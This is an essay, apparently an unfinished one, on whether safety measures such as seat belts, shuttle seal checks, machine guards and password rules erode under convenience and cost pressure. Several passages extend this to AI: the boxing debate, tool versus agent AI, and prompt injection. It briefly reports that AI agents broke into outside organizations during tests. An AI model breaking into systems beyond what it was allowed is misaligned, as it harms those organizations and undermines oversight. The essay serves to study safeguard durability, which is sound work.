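# Whether safety measures survive convenience and commercial pressure

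## What a safeguard is and how it is lost

A safeguard is any device, rule, check or commitment whose purpose is to prevent harm from a technology. Safety engineers use a similarly wide definition. *Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006) reviewed the terms used in the nuclear, oil and process industries and proposed counting any physical or non-physical means planned to prevent, control or limit an accident. Some safeguards depend on their users much more than others. Air bags and seat belts protect people in many of the same crashes, but an air bag inflates automatically when sensors in the car detect a hard enough impact, while a seat belt protects a driver only if the driver fastens it on every trip.

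A safeguard can work well when it is installed but be removed, switched off or ignored a year later because it slows people down or costs money. It is durable if it is still present, switched on and effective after long use under pressure. There are four main views about what decides this. Pessimists hold that safeguards wear away by default, while others think that good design, outside rules or the commercial interest of the firms selling the technology preserves them. Most of the long-run evidence comes from cars, factories, medicine and ordinary software, but AI developers and their customers are now also deciding which checks they will put up with.

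A less durable safeguard can save more lives than a durable one. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, drawing on evaluations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, estimates that seat belts saved 15,485 lives in 2012 and frontal air bags 2,930. Belts work only if people wear them, but they saved about five times as many lives because most people do. According to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), 91.2 percent of adults in front seats wore a belt in 2024, yet the unbelted made up 39.7 percent of the daytime deaths in those seats. Belts cut a car occupant's risk of death by 45 percent, so if belted and unbelted people crashed equally often and equally hard, the unbelted would make up only about 15 percent of the deaths. Evidently people who skip the belt also crash more often or harder, so a safeguard that depends on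 their choice is missing where it would help most.

### Five kinds of safeguard

Built-in protection is part of the product and works without the user doing anything. An interlock stops a machine from running until a safety condition is met. A warning signals a danger and leaves whoever notices it to decide what to do. Human approval means a person must agree before an action goes ahead. An organizational commitment is a rule or promise an organization makes about its own conduct.

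Applying these kinds to AI requires three terms. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on computers, for example by editing files or sending messages. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs or actions into classes, here allowed or blocked. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards.

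| Kind | Everyday example | AI example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in protection | Air bag | An agent on a computer with no internet connection | Nothing from the user |
| Interlock | A car that will not start until the driver buckles up | A classifier that blocks a dangerous request | The user not finding a way around |
| Warning | Smoke alarm | A notice that an agent is about to delete files | Somebody noticing and acting |
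| Human approval | A supervisor's signature before welding starts | A prompt that holds the agent until the user agrees | A person who really looks |
| Organizational commitment | An airline's maintenance schedule | A frontier safety framework | The organization keeping its word when that is costly |

Sklet describes an earlier scheme of this kind by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. It runs from physical barriers to functional ones, such as interlocks, then to symbolic ones, which people can disregard, and finally to "incorporeal" ones, such as rules, which exist only in the user's knowledge. Organizational commitments fit awkwardly into this scheme. Sklet would call many of them risk-influencing factors rather than barriers, because they affect an accident only indirectly, as regular testing of a gas detector does. The distinction is fair, and it points to a weakness in such commitments.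 If a company quietly stops testing its detectors, the lapse has no visible effect until there is a gas leak.

Workplace safety agencies rank safeguards partly by how much they depend on people. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the US research institute for occupational safety, puts removing the hazard first, then substituting something safer, then engineering controls. Procedures and protective equipment come last because they need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. OSHA's *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025) classes interlocks and machine guards as engineering controls, and warnings as administrative controls, which rank lower. NIOSH adds that the most effective engineering controls prevent users from interfering with them and do not make the work harder, which implies that some engineering controls can be tampered with or do make the work harder.

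### Five ways of losing one

A bypass is the deliberate disabling, removal or circumvention of a safeguard, either for one task or permanently. The Transportation Research Board's *Historical Experience with Seat Belt Use Technologies* (2004) describes how American cars of the early 1970s buzzed at unbelted drivers, many of whom tied a knot in the belt or fastened it and tucked it behind the seat. Volkswagen later sold Rabbits with belts that crossed the rider automatically, and owners disconnected an estimated 22 percent of them. In *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt* (1982), the US Office of Technology Assessment expected a higher rate among the general public, since Rabbit owners already favored belts more than the average driver did.

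Manufacturers also remove safeguards, but more often they never install them. General Motors told the government in 1970 that it would put air bags in all its cars by 1975. In 1973 it cut its plan for the 1974 and 1975 models from 1 million cars to 150,000. It built about 10,000 and then cancelled production. The company cited weak demand, though its officials acknowledged that it had done little to promote air bags. Meanwhile, a court had overturned a proposed air-bag rule. Almost all the lost protection was never installed, so no one could have seen it disappear.

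A legislature or regulator can also weaken the rule behind a safeguard, as Congress did when it barred NHTSA from requiring belt interlocks. The last kind of loss is the hardest to see because the check formally stays in place while people become less attentive. In approval fatigue, people's attention declines because they have to approve many mostly harmless actions. In what the sociologist Diane Vaughan named normalization of deviance, an organization comes to treat departures from its safety standard as acceptable because nothing bad has followed.

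### Convenience and commercial pressure

Every safeguard carries some safety tax, which is the extra money, time or lost performance it involves compared with going without it. Under the pressure of convenience, the burden falls on the user, who gives up time or effort and tends to bypass the safeguard. Under commercial pressure, it falls on a firm, which gives up money, speed or market share and tends to drop the safeguard or never build it. Relieving one pressure does not necessarily relieve the other. For example, a better buckle can make a seat belt easier to use, but it does not lower the price of an air bag.

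The two pressures overlap. Annoyed customers buy less, and a factory's production target leaves the machine operator short of time. Convenience can also work in a safeguard's favour. If protection is on by default, it applies unless the user makes the effort to switch it off.

### Present, on and working

Judging a safeguard's durability means asking whether it is present, whether it is on, and whether it works. These questions resemble a list that Sklet takes from the US Department of Energy, whose accident investigators separate barriers that were in place and performed in some way, barriers that were in place but that nobody used, and barriers that should have been there and were not. Judging durability beforehand is harder than investigating a single past accident, because it requires considering accidents that have not happened.

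Smoke alarms show why counting installed devices is not enough to tell whether people are protected. Nearly every American household has one. Yet of the home fires that killed someone between 2012 and 2016, 40 percent had no alarm and in another 17 percent the alarm failed to operate, according to Safety+Health's *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms*. Among the failed alarms, 43 percent had missing or disconnected batteries. In an earlier count, the National Fire Protection Association's *Home Fire Deaths and Smoke Alarm Fact Sheet* lists nuisance alarms, which users see as false alarms, as the leading reason for disconnecting them. NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* reports that in fires large enough to set off an alarm, hardwired alarms operated 94 percent of the time and battery alarms 81 percent, though households with hardwired alarms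 may differ in other ways. Some owners also don't know that an alarm is faulty. A survey described in Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *NFPA highlights importance of working smoke alarms in U.S. homes* found that about 16 percent of households that believed all their alarms worked had at least one with a fault.

A safeguard can also be in place and switched on but do no good. The rule that replaced the belt interlock required a chime and a light lasting four to eight seconds. Researchers watched drivers leave a rental-car terminal at Phoenix airport and found that 13.1 percent of those with the reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8 percent of those without it. Risk compensation, a subtler threat, occurs when people take more risk because a safeguard makes an activity safer or makes it feel safer. The economist Sam Peltzman claimed that car-safety rules had shifted deaths from occupants to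 pedestrians in this way, but critics have disputed both his theory and his data.

### A simple model of the decision

Much of the disagreement between the four views becomes clearer with a small inequality. A person keeps the safeguard when

c < p·h + q·f

Here c is the burden of using the safeguard once, p is the chance that omitting it causes harm that time, and h is the harm to the person deciding. Similarly, q is the chance of being caught, and f is the penalty. The left side is the burden of complying, and the right side is the expected loss from omitting the safeguard.

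Suppose a safeguard takes ten seconds and the user's time is worth $54 an hour. Then c is $0.15. If p is 1 in 100,000 and the total harm is $50,000, the expected loss is $0.50 per use. These numbers are illustrative, but p is based on an estimate by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, that about 1 in 100,000 car trips in the United States in the 1970s ended in a disabling injury.

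| Case | c | p·h | q·f | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider bears all the harm | $0.15 | $0.50 | $0 | Kept |
| Decider bears a tenth of it | $0.15 | $0.05 | $0 | Dropped |
| A tenth, plus a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $200 penalty | $0.15 | $0.05 | $0.20 | Kept |
| A tenth, no penalty, but the safeguard takes three seconds | $0.045 | $0.05 | $0 | Kept |

The danger is the same in both cases, but other people bear more of it in the second. With these figures, the safeguard survives unaided only if the decision-maker bears more than 30 percent of the harm. Strictly, p should count only the harm that the safeguard would have prevented. For a device that halves the risk, the expected loss in the first case falls to $0.25, which is still enough for the safeguard to survive.

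Those who trust design want to lower c, as in the last row, and they can even push it below zero. Taking out an air bag is more trouble for a driver than leaving it in, so the driver keeps it whatever the other terms are. For the manufacturer, c is what the same device costs to build and sell, and General Motors gave up over that cost. Advocates of outside rules work on q and f. Both are needed, since a $200 fine that nobody imposes adds nothing. Those who trust commercial interest expect customers and insurers to raise h for the firm, so that harm to other people comes back to it as lost business. Court-ordered damages belong partly to each of the last two camps, since a public institution imposes them but they work by making the firm bear more of the harm.

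The pessimists expect c to outweigh the terms on the right. Their best argument is that people bear c on every use but almost never see the terms on the right. Slovic and colleagues made this case for seat belts: each safe trip rewards drivers who did not buckle up and gives those who did no visible return for their trouble. People also seem to give small probabilities less weight than the formula does. In a farm-management game they describe, players could insure against several hazards with equal expected losses. Only 33 percent insured against the rarest and most ruinous hazard, while 73 percent insured against the most likely one.

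Considering the risk over a lifetime of driving may persuade more people to wear seat belts. Over 40,000 trips, or roughly fifty years of driving, the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33 percent. Counting all the trips doesn't change the inequality, because it multiplies both sides by 40,000, giving $6,000 of time against $20,000 of expected loss. But 39 percent of the participants who saw the lifetime odds expected to wear belts more often, while about 10 percent of those who saw the single-trip odds expected any change. Each group also read a statement arguing for the conclusion that matched its odds, which may partly explain the difference, and nobody checked what the participants did in their cars. Slovic and colleagues doubted that the effect would last through thousands of uneventful trips. If it did not, they wrote, strictly enforced laws or devices such as air bags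 might be the only way to protect most motorists.

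## The view that safeguards wear away by default

Pessimists extend Slovic and colleagues' doubt about seat belts to safeguards in general. Their case has four premises:

1. Using a safeguard costs something every time.
2. Leaving it out usually has no visible consequence.
3. People and firms therefore learn that leaving it out is safe.
4. Firms that leave it out gain on competitors that keep it.

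If all four are true, a safeguard can disappear without anyone deciding to give up on safety.

Arithmetic supports the premise about invisible consequences. At the injury rate Slovic's group used, 1 in 100,000 trips, a driver who leaves the seat belt off a thousand times has a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing go wrong. The danger is even harder to notice when there are backups. Suppose a plant has ten dangerous events a year and two independent barriers, each of which stops 99 events in 100. It can expect an accident about once in a thousand years. If it drops one barrier, it can expect one about every ten years. The risk has risen a hundredfold, but the managers who saved the money may well have changed jobs before an accident happens.

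### Drift toward the limit of safe operation

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained why small savings tend to add up in one direction. He described everyday work as movement within a space with three edges, beyond which the firm fails financially, the workload exceeds what people will accept, or the work stops being safe. Inside these limits people have a good deal of freedom, and they keep trying slightly different ways of doing the job, which Rasmussen compared to the random jostling of gas molecules. But workers notice which methods take less effort, and managers push for those that cost less. Both pressures move work away from bankruptcy and overwork and toward the edge of safety.

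People rarely see that edge, because a well-designed plant has several overlapping defences and breaking one of them has no immediate effect. Where the edge lies for one worker also depends on which defences other people have broken. One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different departments had made decisions about loading, passenger numbers, timetables and docking, each trying to keep costs down, and none of them could see how those decisions combined. He interpreted the court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl the same way.

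Safety campaigns can counter the drift, but Rasmussen thought they work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He had more hope for making the limit visible and letting people learn to cope near it. His prediction was also conditional, in that he thought defences are likely to degenerate when the pressure for cost-effectiveness dominates. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned his description into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift. This confirms that his assumptions are enough to cause it, but not that a particular factory or software firm meets them.

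### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary seal and a backup, and neither NASA nor the booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch them. In its 1986 report, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how both organizations responded as evidence of damage came in.

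| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a test, the joint opened under pressure instead of closing | Thiokol kept the design, over the objections of NASA engineers |
| November 1980 | Nobody could confirm that the backup ring would seal at higher pressures | NASA listed the joint as having a backup |
| November 1981 | Hot gas ate 0.053 inch into a primary ring on the second flight | They left the damage out of the top-level review before the next flight |
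| December 1982 to March 1983 | Further tests showed that the backup could fail once the joint opened | NASA relisted the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February to March 1984 | Gas eroded two more primary rings | They approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion" |
| January 1985 | On the coldest flight so far, soot got past primary rings and heat reached a backup | They kept flying |

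Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recounts developing the idea of normalization of deviance while reconstructing these decisions from an archive of more than 122,000 pages. In the resulting book, she described a five-step cycle in which engineers saw a sign of danger, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The outcome of each review became the standard for the next.

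The engineers had originally expected no damage to the rings, but by March 1984 they were asking how much damage a ring could take. Thiokol had calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inch of a ring, and in the laboratory a ring had still sealed with a simulated loss of 0.095 inch. Staff at NASA's Marshall center, which managed the boosters, therefore recorded that erosion was "not a constraint to future launches".

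One of NASA's checks probably made the problem worse. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joints to test the rings for leaks. NASA raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, and engineers at both Marshall and Thiokol concluded that the air was blowing holes in the putty that shielded the rings. Inspectors found damage in the joints between booster segments on only one of the first nine flights. Once 200 pounds became the official pressure, they found erosion or escaped gas in those joints on more than half the missions.

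Damage to the booster seals became ordinary. The commission's flight-by-flight record shows erosion, soot or signs of heat at a seal on 12 of the 15 flights it lists between February 1984 and the accident. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why this did not alarm people. A clean flight after a bad one suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. An unprecedented incident seemed unlikely to happen again. Once damage was frequent, engineers took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted.

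The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. It was 36°F at liftoff. The engineers had too little data to persuade NASA that the cold was dangerous, and after years of safe returns, it had in effect become their job to prove it. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion.

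The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next, according to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. If the true risk had been 1 in 25 per flight, there would still have been a 38 percent chance of 24 safe flights, so nobody could tell from the record whether the shuttle was fairly safe or very dangerous.

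Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct. She studied the three most controversial rule violations in the Presidential Commission's account and found that NASA staff had followed the rules in each case. She concluded that the accident was a mistake rather than a crime. The commission also said that the officials who approved the launch did not know about the recent O-ring problems or the engineers' continuing objections. Vaughan replies that everyone at the agency knew about the erosion, but that senior officials depended on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious it was. Her account is more troubling for anyone trying to preserve safeguards, because punishing rule-breakers would not have prevented a drift that happened within the rules.

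The reforms after Challenger wore away too. The commission had called for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA set up the office, but each center's safety staff still reported to the center's director and were funded by the activities they oversaw. Budget decisions by the White House and Congress undermined other improvements. Over the years, NASA came to treat foam strikes as acceptable, and in 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia.

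### What pessimists predicted about AI

Early debates about AI safety often centered on isolation, the idea that developers could keep a dangerously capable system on a sealed computer and let it communicate only with trained gatekeepers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "They won't" in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book about the dangers of superhuman AI.

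They say they were already arguing fifteen years ago that an isolated AI would be "safe but useless". People build AI because they want it to affect the world, which it couldn't do from computers buried in concrete. An AI that can read email and browse the web earns more money, and a company that held its AI back would lose out to a more reckless one. They add that isolation would fail even if developers tried it, because the AI could still affect the world through whoever carried out its plans. That claim is about whether isolation works and has no bearing on whether developers would keep it up.

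Events have supported Yudkowsky and Soares on total isolation. Companies do connect their models to the internet and let them run code, which If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* attributes to business sense and customer demand. But Yudkowsky and Soares also call boxing advanced AI "rather quaint", and partial isolation is now standard security advice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points companies that deploy agents to sandboxes, which are closed-off environments for running software, as well as to strict limits on access and monitoring for unusual behavior. Companies may not follow this advice. Even so, developers gave up a safeguard that would have made the product worthless, and versions that limit the product less remain in use or at least available.

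Gwern Branwen developed the economic side of this view in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since revised). He was responding to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed keeping AI as a tool, with human decisions as the safeguard. A tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent also carries the action out.

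Branwen objects that a human overseer slows the whole system down. If the overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to act, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast. This safety tax rises as AI improves, even if the check takes no longer. Suppose a machine needs a minute to prepare a decision and a person needs a minute to check it. Removing the person doubles the speed. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the process takes 66 seconds with the person and 6 without, so removing the person makes it 11 times as fast.

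He also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to look up or which data to learn from will learn better. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so with enough experience it should perform at least as well as a tool. He therefore expected people to systematically prefer agents unless the agents were considerably worse. He allowed that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop this, "but the pressure will always be there".

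This forecast was right about the direction, since AI companies now sell agents and customers buy them. It is less clear how completely it will come true. Many agents still need permission for some actions, and agents can be given limited powers that fall between pure advice and full autonomy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* takes the opposite view to Branwen's, that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic new policies. Branwen's caveat also makes his view hard to refute, because he can describe any firm that keeps a human check as resisting the pressure for now.

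Some of these losses may not reduce safety. One of Branwen's examples is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. By around 2007, the humans' mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. A human check that introduces more errors than it catches is no longer a safeguard, and dropping it is sensible.

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents. Willison (2025) quotes the main passages in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger is chiefly concerned that companies let unreliable model output trigger important actions. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting text in something the agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, companies become less careful or skip human oversight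 on the grounds that "it worked last time", and they take the absence of a successful attack as proof of good security.

The parallel with NASA is only partial. The engineers Vaughan studied examined the damage before every flight and believed they understood it. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, whom Willison quoted in August 2025, says that no agent is secure against prompt injection and that most developers are "just pretending" the problem isn't there. If he is right, these developers are closer to the knowing risk-takers Vaughan looked for at NASA and did not find. Penalties might deter such developers, though they could not have deterred NASA's engineers.

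Rehberger was mostly describing a drift already under way, so he left no dated forecast to check. Eight months later, Max Corbridge still saw that drift, saying in SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026) that companies were adopting agents much faster than they were securing them. Corbridge runs a company that secures agents, so he has an interest in saying so. Willison had wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused a disaster that made headlines. Agents did make headlines in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that theirs had broken into outside organizations during tests. But those incidents did not depend on instructions planted by an attacker, so they offer little evidence about Rehberger's main worry.

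### Organizations that keep their checks

Rasmussen and Vaughan traced the drift backward from a capsized ferry and a lost shuttle. Studies that start from accidents leave out organizations that faced similar pressure and kept their defences. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were, as Vaughan points out.

Her evidence also counts against any claim that pressure wears away every safeguard. In the years when NASA flew with eroded seals, it always halted flights to fix problems it regarded as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. The agency faced the same budget and schedule pressure in both cases, but staff came to accept only the danger that was ambiguous. The premise that people learn to regard omissions as safe therefore seems to hold mainly where the warning signs are open to interpretation.

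In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that ran dangerous operations for years with very few serious accidents, which they called high-reliability organizations. Their main cases were US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. In a 1987 article on carriers, they reported that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has the authority and the duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger, and that superiors do not punish a sailor who turns out to be wrong. Stopping is seriously disruptive when aircraft overhead are running low on fuel. Crews also regularly walk the whole deck looking for loose objects that a jet engine could suck in. The Navy has kept up such practices for decades, although its crews turn over every few years.

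The Berkeley group also selected its cases, choosing organizations with good records. Its studies therefore cannot show how common such organizations are, but they show that costly checks can survive a long time.

Pessimists reply that these organizations were shielded from competition. The navy does not have to compete for customers with rivals that skip the deck search, air traffic control is a government monopoly, and Pacific Gas and Electric was a regulated monopoly. The reply has some force because the Berkeley cases do not test the premise about competitors. Formal models of competition suggest that rivals can drive safety down, but only under certain assumptions.

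But protection from competition cannot explain why the checks lasted. NASA was also a government agency and did not depend on sales, yet budgets and launch schedules were enough to make it drift from its safety standards. Pacific Gas and Electric is even harder to reconcile with that explanation. In 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the 2018 Camp Fire, which started when worn hardware broke on one of its old transmission lines. The Berkeley researchers had studied other parts of the company's operations, but the transmission business had no competitors either.

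A better explanation is how quickly people see the results of an omission. On a carrier, a loose bolt can wreck an engine the same day, in front of the people who should have picked it up. In terms of the inequality c < p·h + q·f, both the chance of harm and the decider's share of it are high, and people can see this without statistics. In contrast, nobody could see that an O-ring had eroded until the shuttle's boosters were recovered, and the managers who accepted the erosion weren't risking their own lives on the flight.

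People notice the loss of some AI safeguards much sooner than others. If an agent deletes a user's files, the user finds out quickly and has a reason to restore the check that would have prevented it. But if a company gives an agent access to data it does not need, nothing happens until somebody attacks, perhaps years later, and each month without an attack makes the extra access look more reasonable.

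## The view that safeguards last when the safe way is the easy way

When a safeguard falls out of use, many designers blame its design rather than the pressure that pessimists point to. They argue that if people keep bypassing a device, it probably doesn't fit the work, and the remedy is to change the device rather than lecture its users. In the inequality c < p·h + q·f, that means lowering c, the burden of each use.

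### Passwords and the price of a minute

The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder stated this idea early, in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose list of design principles ended with "psychological acceptability". This principle calls for an interface so easy that users apply the protection "routinely and automatically". The protection should also match the user's idea of what needs protecting, because people make mistakes when they have to translate their aims into an unfamiliar scheme. The programmers' handbook *24 Deadly Sins of Software Security* still described the principles as valid more than 35 years later.

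In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Anne Adams and Angela Sasse used 139 questionnaires and 30 interviews to study what happens when workplace password rules are hard to follow. Employees who had to remember several passwords and keep changing them wrote them down or chose easy sequences, such as a name followed by 1, then 2. Security departments had told them little about the threats. Adams and Sasse wanted better-designed rules, but also wanted employers to explain the dangers to staff.

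A decade later, Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that the people who needed educating were the security experts. Users who ignore security advice are behaving rationally, he wrote, because following it costs them more than it saves. His test for a piece of advice was

ΔCost < Δp · H

Here ΔCost is the extra effort of following the advice, Δp is the reduction in a user's chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm a victim suffers. This is the earlier inequality without the penalty term.

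If an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, the average loss is six minutes per user per year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes each user longer than one second a day to follow therefore wastes more time than the attack does, even if it prevents every attack.

Herley applied the same reasoning to phishing, in which fake websites trick people into giving away their passwords. He put the annual losses in the United States at $60 million, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage, that pays for less than three minutes of a person's time. If each of those adults spent one minute a day checking web addresses, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, about 265 times the losses.

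Certificate warnings did even worse. A certificate is a digital document that confirms a website's identity, and browsers warn users when the certificate has expired or doesn't match the site. Herley found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved a user from harm. Phishing sites hardly ever used certificates, so nearly every warning was about an honest site with a clerical error.

This argument mixes two claims. The first is that following some advice burdens the population as a whole more than the attack does, so people are better off ignoring it. The second is that banks reimburse most victims, so users gain little from being careful even when care would prevent large losses. If only the second is true, it is still sensible for a user to ignore the advice, but the bank pays for the losses.

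The calculation also omits the losses that people's existing care was preventing. The $60 million is what phishing cost when many people were already taking some care, so it limits only how much *more* care could save. Losses might rise steeply if everybody stopped being careful. Herley thought most of the advice did some good, but he objected that experts treated users' time as free.

Official guidance on passwords has moved toward Herley's view. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advised organizations to stop demanding regular password changes and mixtures of letters, digits and symbols, and in 2025 it made this a requirement. The old rules, which had annoyed office workers for decades, are disappearing, and if Herley is right, dropping them is a gain.

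### Guards on factory machines

Factory machines are a harder test than password rules, because workers who bypass a guard often risk injuring their own hands. A typical metal-cutting machine works behind a door, and an interlock stops the tool when the door opens. The interlock's switch detects a small metal key attached to the door, so a worker who plugs a spare key into the switch can run the machine with the door open.

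Researchers working for Germany's accident insurers carried out the first large study of why people bypass protective devices on machines. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, collected 940 questionnaires about metalworking firms. About 65 percent came from inspectors and company safety specialists, and the rest from other people attending training courses. On average, respondents estimated that workers had bypassed about 37 percent of protective devices. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines*, break this down into 14 percent bypassed permanently and 23 percent temporarily.

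Inspectors also documented 202 bypasses that they noticed on their rounds or that staff pointed out, and asked the operators why they had been made. The sample probably overrepresents bypasses that are easy to see compared with those hidden in software, but it is still the best evidence for the designers' case. Some 30 to 40 percent of the machines whose guards had been bypassed for automatic running or setup had no safe way to do the job with the guard working. Most of the bypasses were not on old machines, since 58 percent of the 202 involved machines dating from 1995 or later. About half involved machines with the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European rules.

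Bypassing was also quick and easy. It took about 12 minutes on average, and in about three-quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy a tool. Suppose a guard delays an operator by 30 seconds each time they reach into the machine. After 24 interventions, a bypass has saved the 12 minutes it took to set up. A tougher switch that took an hour to defeat would raise that number only to 120, which a busy operator might reach within days. Removing the 30-second delay would work better than a tougher switch because operators would no longer have that reason to bypass the guard.

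In *Machine safety* (KANBrief, 2012), Ralf Apfeld says manufacturers should first design machines that give people as little reason as possible to bypass the guards. They can then make bypassing harder, for instance with coded keys, and program the controls to detect it. Operators wanted similar changes. About 11 percent of their suggestions were for a better view of the work, and another 8 percent were for a new operating mode, such as one for watching the process up close.

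But the same study also provides some support for the pessimists' view. When workers had bypassed a guard for one task, they left it bypassed during normal automatic running in 69 percent of cases. Bypassing a guard for a ten-minute setup can therefore leave people unprotected all day.

Operators also saw much less danger in the bypass than inspectors and safety specialists did, with average hazard ratings of 2.53 and 4.23 on a scale from 1 to 6. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to experience, since after a thousand uneventful repetitions people come to believe that nothing ever happens. This is a practical example of the pessimists' premise about invisible consequences.

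Herley believed that ordinary users often judged risks better than experts did, so the inspectors could be the ones who were wrong. In factories, the evidence mostly supports the inspectors. The 202 machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, although the bypass was not necessarily the sole cause. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) puts injuries from bypassed machine guards at about 10,000 a year, some of them fatal. Five percent of the operators did not know that someone had bypassed the guard on their machine, so they had not weighed the risk.

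*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a newer survey that covers more industries. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) surveyed 839 people, most of them safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that workers had bypassed safeguards on 27.2 percent of machines.

| | 2006 study | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940 | 839 |
| Industries | Metalworking | Many |
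| What they estimated | Share of protective devices bypassed | Share of machines with bypassed safeguards |
| Permanently | 14% | 10% |
| Temporarily | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

This should not be read as a fall of ten percentage points, because the 37 percent counts devices and the newer estimate counts machines. If a worker bypasses one of the four guards on a machine, that is 25 percent of the guards but 100 percent of the machines. The insurers' own press office confused the two in a DGUV release, which reported the 37 percent of devices as 37 percent of machines. The mix of industries also matters, since the newer estimate for woodworking and metalworking was 39.6 percent of machines.

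There may still have been some improvement. If 37 percent of devices were out of action at the time of the first study, the share of machines with at least one bypassed device was probably higher, perhaps higher than 39.6 percent. Of the recent respondents, 57.3 percent thought bypassing had become less common over ten years and 18.5 percent thought it had become more common. All of these figures are based on impressions, since nobody inspected the machines and counted. The insurers also recruited people for the newer survey at trade fairs and seminars and through social media, which may have attracted those who already cared about the subject.

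When asked which tasks most often lead to a bypass, 63.3 percent of respondents named finding and clearing faults, 52.1 percent named setup and adjustment, and 51.1 percent named repair. In all three, the worker usually needs to watch the machine closely while it moves, and a closed door prevents this.

How often guards are bypassed also depends on their type. Of the respondents, 45.4 percent said that movable guards, such as interlocked doors, are bypassed "frequently" or "permanently". For fixed guards, such as fences, 32.1 percent said so. The share was 14.9 percent for a group that includes pressure-sensitive mats, controls that need both hands, and light barriers, which stop the machine when something interrupts a beam. DGUV's explanation is that people find these devices less of a hindrance. A light barrier does not block the view, and it interrupts the work only when someone reaches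 into the danger zone. Designers of AI products hope that automated review of agents' actions will be similarly unobtrusive. But some of the difference may come from how hard these devices are to defeat, since a light barrier has no door switch that can be bypassed with a spare key.

Managers also influence whether safeguards are bypassed. Just over half of respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a bypass. In companies that tolerated bypassing, an estimated 33 percent of machines had bypassed safeguards, compared with 22.9 percent in other companies. The estimated shares with permanent bypasses were 10.9 percent and 5.7 percent. Bypassing had caused accidents in 36.8 percent of the tolerant companies and 17.9 percent of the others.

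These comparisons don't prove that tolerance causes bypassing. A company with awkward machines may have more bypasses and also managers who have given up fighting them. Company size may also explain part of the link, since small firms were both more tolerant and more prone to bypassing. But even if management explained the whole difference, more than a fifth of the machines under strict managers would still have their safeguards bypassed. Those bypasses most likely happen because some jobs are very hard to do with the guard in place.

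### Scoring the incentive to bypass

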